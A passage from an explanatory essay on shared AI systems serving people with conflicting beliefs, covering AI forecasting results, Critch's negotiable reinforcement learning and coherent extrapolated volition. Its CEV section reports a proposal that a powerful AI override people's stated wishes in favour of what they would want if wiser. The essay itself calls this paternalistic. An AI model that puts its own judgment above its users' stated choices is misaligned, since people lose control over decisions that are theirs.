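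Other comparisons show AI systems catching up. The Forecasting Research Institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench* found in July 2026 that several systems were statistically indistinguishable from superforecasters, people with exceptional forecasting records. Good Judgment's *Not So Fast* objects that the human forecasts in that comparison date from 2024, which the institute acknowledges as a limitation. Good Judgment has a commercial interest in human forecasters, but the objection is fair. It doesn't apply to the Metaculus tournaments, where people and bots answer the same questions at about the same time. De Neufville (2026), who works with one of the companies that make AI forecasting agents, reports in *Tetlock Among the Machines* that such agents held five of the top ten places in the summer's Metaculus Cup, a separate competition.

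Few members of any group forecast as well as these professionals, so on questions like those in the tournaments, a good AI system's estimate will usually be better than a member's. But the spring questions all concerned events within about five months, while E takes ten years to settle. A planner also needs *conditional* forecasts, such as how often a town will flood if the government builds a dam and if it doesn't. Alexander (2026), in *The AI Forecasting Agenda*, lists these among the remaining challenges for AI forecasters. They are hard to check because nobody sees what would have happened if the government had chosen differently.

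### People who can refuse

A government can adopt a policy without every citizen's consent, but people considering sharing an AI system can refuse and each get their own, so they have to expect the shared system to be worth having. Critch argues that if they don't, nobody will build it, and whose values it ought to serve won't matter. He is most concerned about two nations that might share a very powerful system. If they cannot agree on its policy, they may race to build separate ones, which leaves each of them less time to make its own system safe. Critch and Russell (2017) make the same point in *Servant of Many Masters* about families who might share household robots and companies that might share a security system.

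In the running example, the power to refuse can change a planner's decision. Suppose each member could give up one unit to run a separate system and use it to gamble on their own forecast, as under plan A.

| Arrangement | If E | If not E | Worth to each, by own beliefs | Total in either state |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shared system, safe plan | (6, 6) | (6, 6) | 6 | 12 |
| Shared system, plan A | (10, 0) | (0, 10) | 8 | 10 |
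| Separate systems | (9, −1) | (−1, 9) | 7 | 8 |

A designer who follows the ex post criterion with equal weights would like the shared system to choose the safe plan. But both members would reject that system, because each expects 7 from going alone. They would then end up with 8 in total. The designer does better to offer plan A, which both members accept and which yields 10. The designer still thinks the safe plan is best, but has to respect the members' beliefs to get their agreement. A government that can impose the safe plan doesn't have this reason to choose plan A.

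This argument doesn't always favour a Pareto optimal policy, because members will accept any system they expect to be better than going alone. If separate systems cost three units each, going alone is worth only 5, and both members would accept the safe plan. A reviewer of *Negotiable Reinforcement Learning for Pareto Optimal Sequential Decision-Making* also doubted that people would insist on Pareto optimality, since they often prefer a fairer outcome. Pareto optimality also isn't enough to secure agreement. Critch points out that a system that serves only one nation is Pareto optimal, but the other nation would be very unlikely to accept it.

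Members who can refuse to take part may also leave a system with shifting weights once it is running. Critch and Russell note that the arrangement succeeds only if the members keep to it after the system has settled their bets. Desai and colleagues tested how the losing side would see its prospects. On firm ground, member 2 expected a good result while the system headed for member 2's square, and that expectation fell sharply when the system turned away. A member in that position has a strong reason to leave. Under fixed weights, a member who predicted badly keeps the same weight and so has less reason to leave. Shifting weights therefore make it easier to start sharing a system but harder to continue, unless the members can bind themselves in advance.

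Critch assumes that the members report their beliefs honestly, know each other's beliefs, and still disagree. If Alice knows that Bob has seen evidence she has not, she should learn from his beliefs instead of betting against them. Critch suggests that she might give up some of her weight in exchange for his information.

### What people would want if they knew more

People who disagree about a fact may still agree to let an AI investigate it. *Coherent extrapolated volition (alignment target)*, an article on the explanatory website Arbital, describes two hypothetical scientists whose figures for the mass of an electron differ by a factor of a million. Each would object to an AI built with the other's figure or with a compromise between the two, but both could accept an AI that works out the mass from the evidence.

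Both members could accept an ex post system if they trust its reasoning, because each would expect its estimate of p(E) to be close to their own. Member 1 expects an estimate near 0.8, which would lead the system to choose plan B, as member 1 wants. Member 2 expects an estimate near 0.2, which would lead it to choose the safe plan. Arbital acknowledges that such agreement is easier before the AI has given its answer. Still, the members have agreed on a method, and whoever is disappointed can examine how the system reached its estimate. The scientists can agree more easily because neither stands to lose land or money if the other is right.

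Arbital's example is part of the case for *coherent extrapolated volition*, the AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky's proposal for what an extremely advanced AI should do. *Coherent Extrapolated Volition* (Yudkowsky 2004) introduces the idea with Fred, who wants a diamond and asks for box A because he thinks the diamond is inside. His helper knows it is in box B. Yudkowsky says that Fred's *volition* is for box B, because he would choose it if he knew the facts. For humanity as a whole, the AI would similarly act on what people would want if they knew more, thought faster, were more like the people they wish they were, and had grown up further together. It would do so only to the extent that these wishes agree.

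The part about knowing more resembles the ex post planner's approach. Fred still wants the diamond, and the helper corrects only his belief about where it is. A commenter on *Harsanyi's Social Aggregation Theorem and what it means for CEV* suggests a matching Pareto principle, in which unanimity would mean what everyone would want if they knew the probabilities as well as the AI did. This restates the Pareto principle using the planner's probabilities. If the AI gives E a probability of 0.5, the informed members would reject plans A and F, as an ex post planner with equal weights does.

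The approaches differ on plan B. At the same probability, this plan is better than the safe plan for member 1 but worse for member 2. An ex post planner with equal weights rejects it because member 2 loses more than member 1 gains. Yudkowsky's AI would look for agreement first, and might leave the matter alone if it found none. In Arbital's example, the AI should stop people from being destroyed, which nearly everyone would want, but should not interfere with their choice of pizza toppings.

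The rest of Yudkowsky's proposal goes well beyond correcting beliefs. In another of his examples, Fred wants to kill Steve out of hatred but also hopes to become someone who hates nobody. The AI would give more weight to who Fred hopes to become, and so would not count the murder as part of his volition. An ex post planner that changed people's utilities in this way would be strongly paternalistic.

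Yudkowsky warns people against overriding each other's wishes in this way. If a friend has heard the argument and still disagrees, he thinks "that settles it", because people are too unreliable at working out what others would want and too eager to interfere. But he doesn't apply this rule to a very powerful AI. He doesn't think a genie that warns Fred his wish is dangerous and then grants it anyway has helped him.

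That exception requires a great deal of trust in the AI, and Arbital advises against making this proposal the goal of the first advanced AI. The proposal is meant for people who are extremely confident that they can give an AI complicated goals without error. An ex post system requires less trust, because it has to estimate only the chance of E and the members' present utilities, not what they would want if they were wiser.
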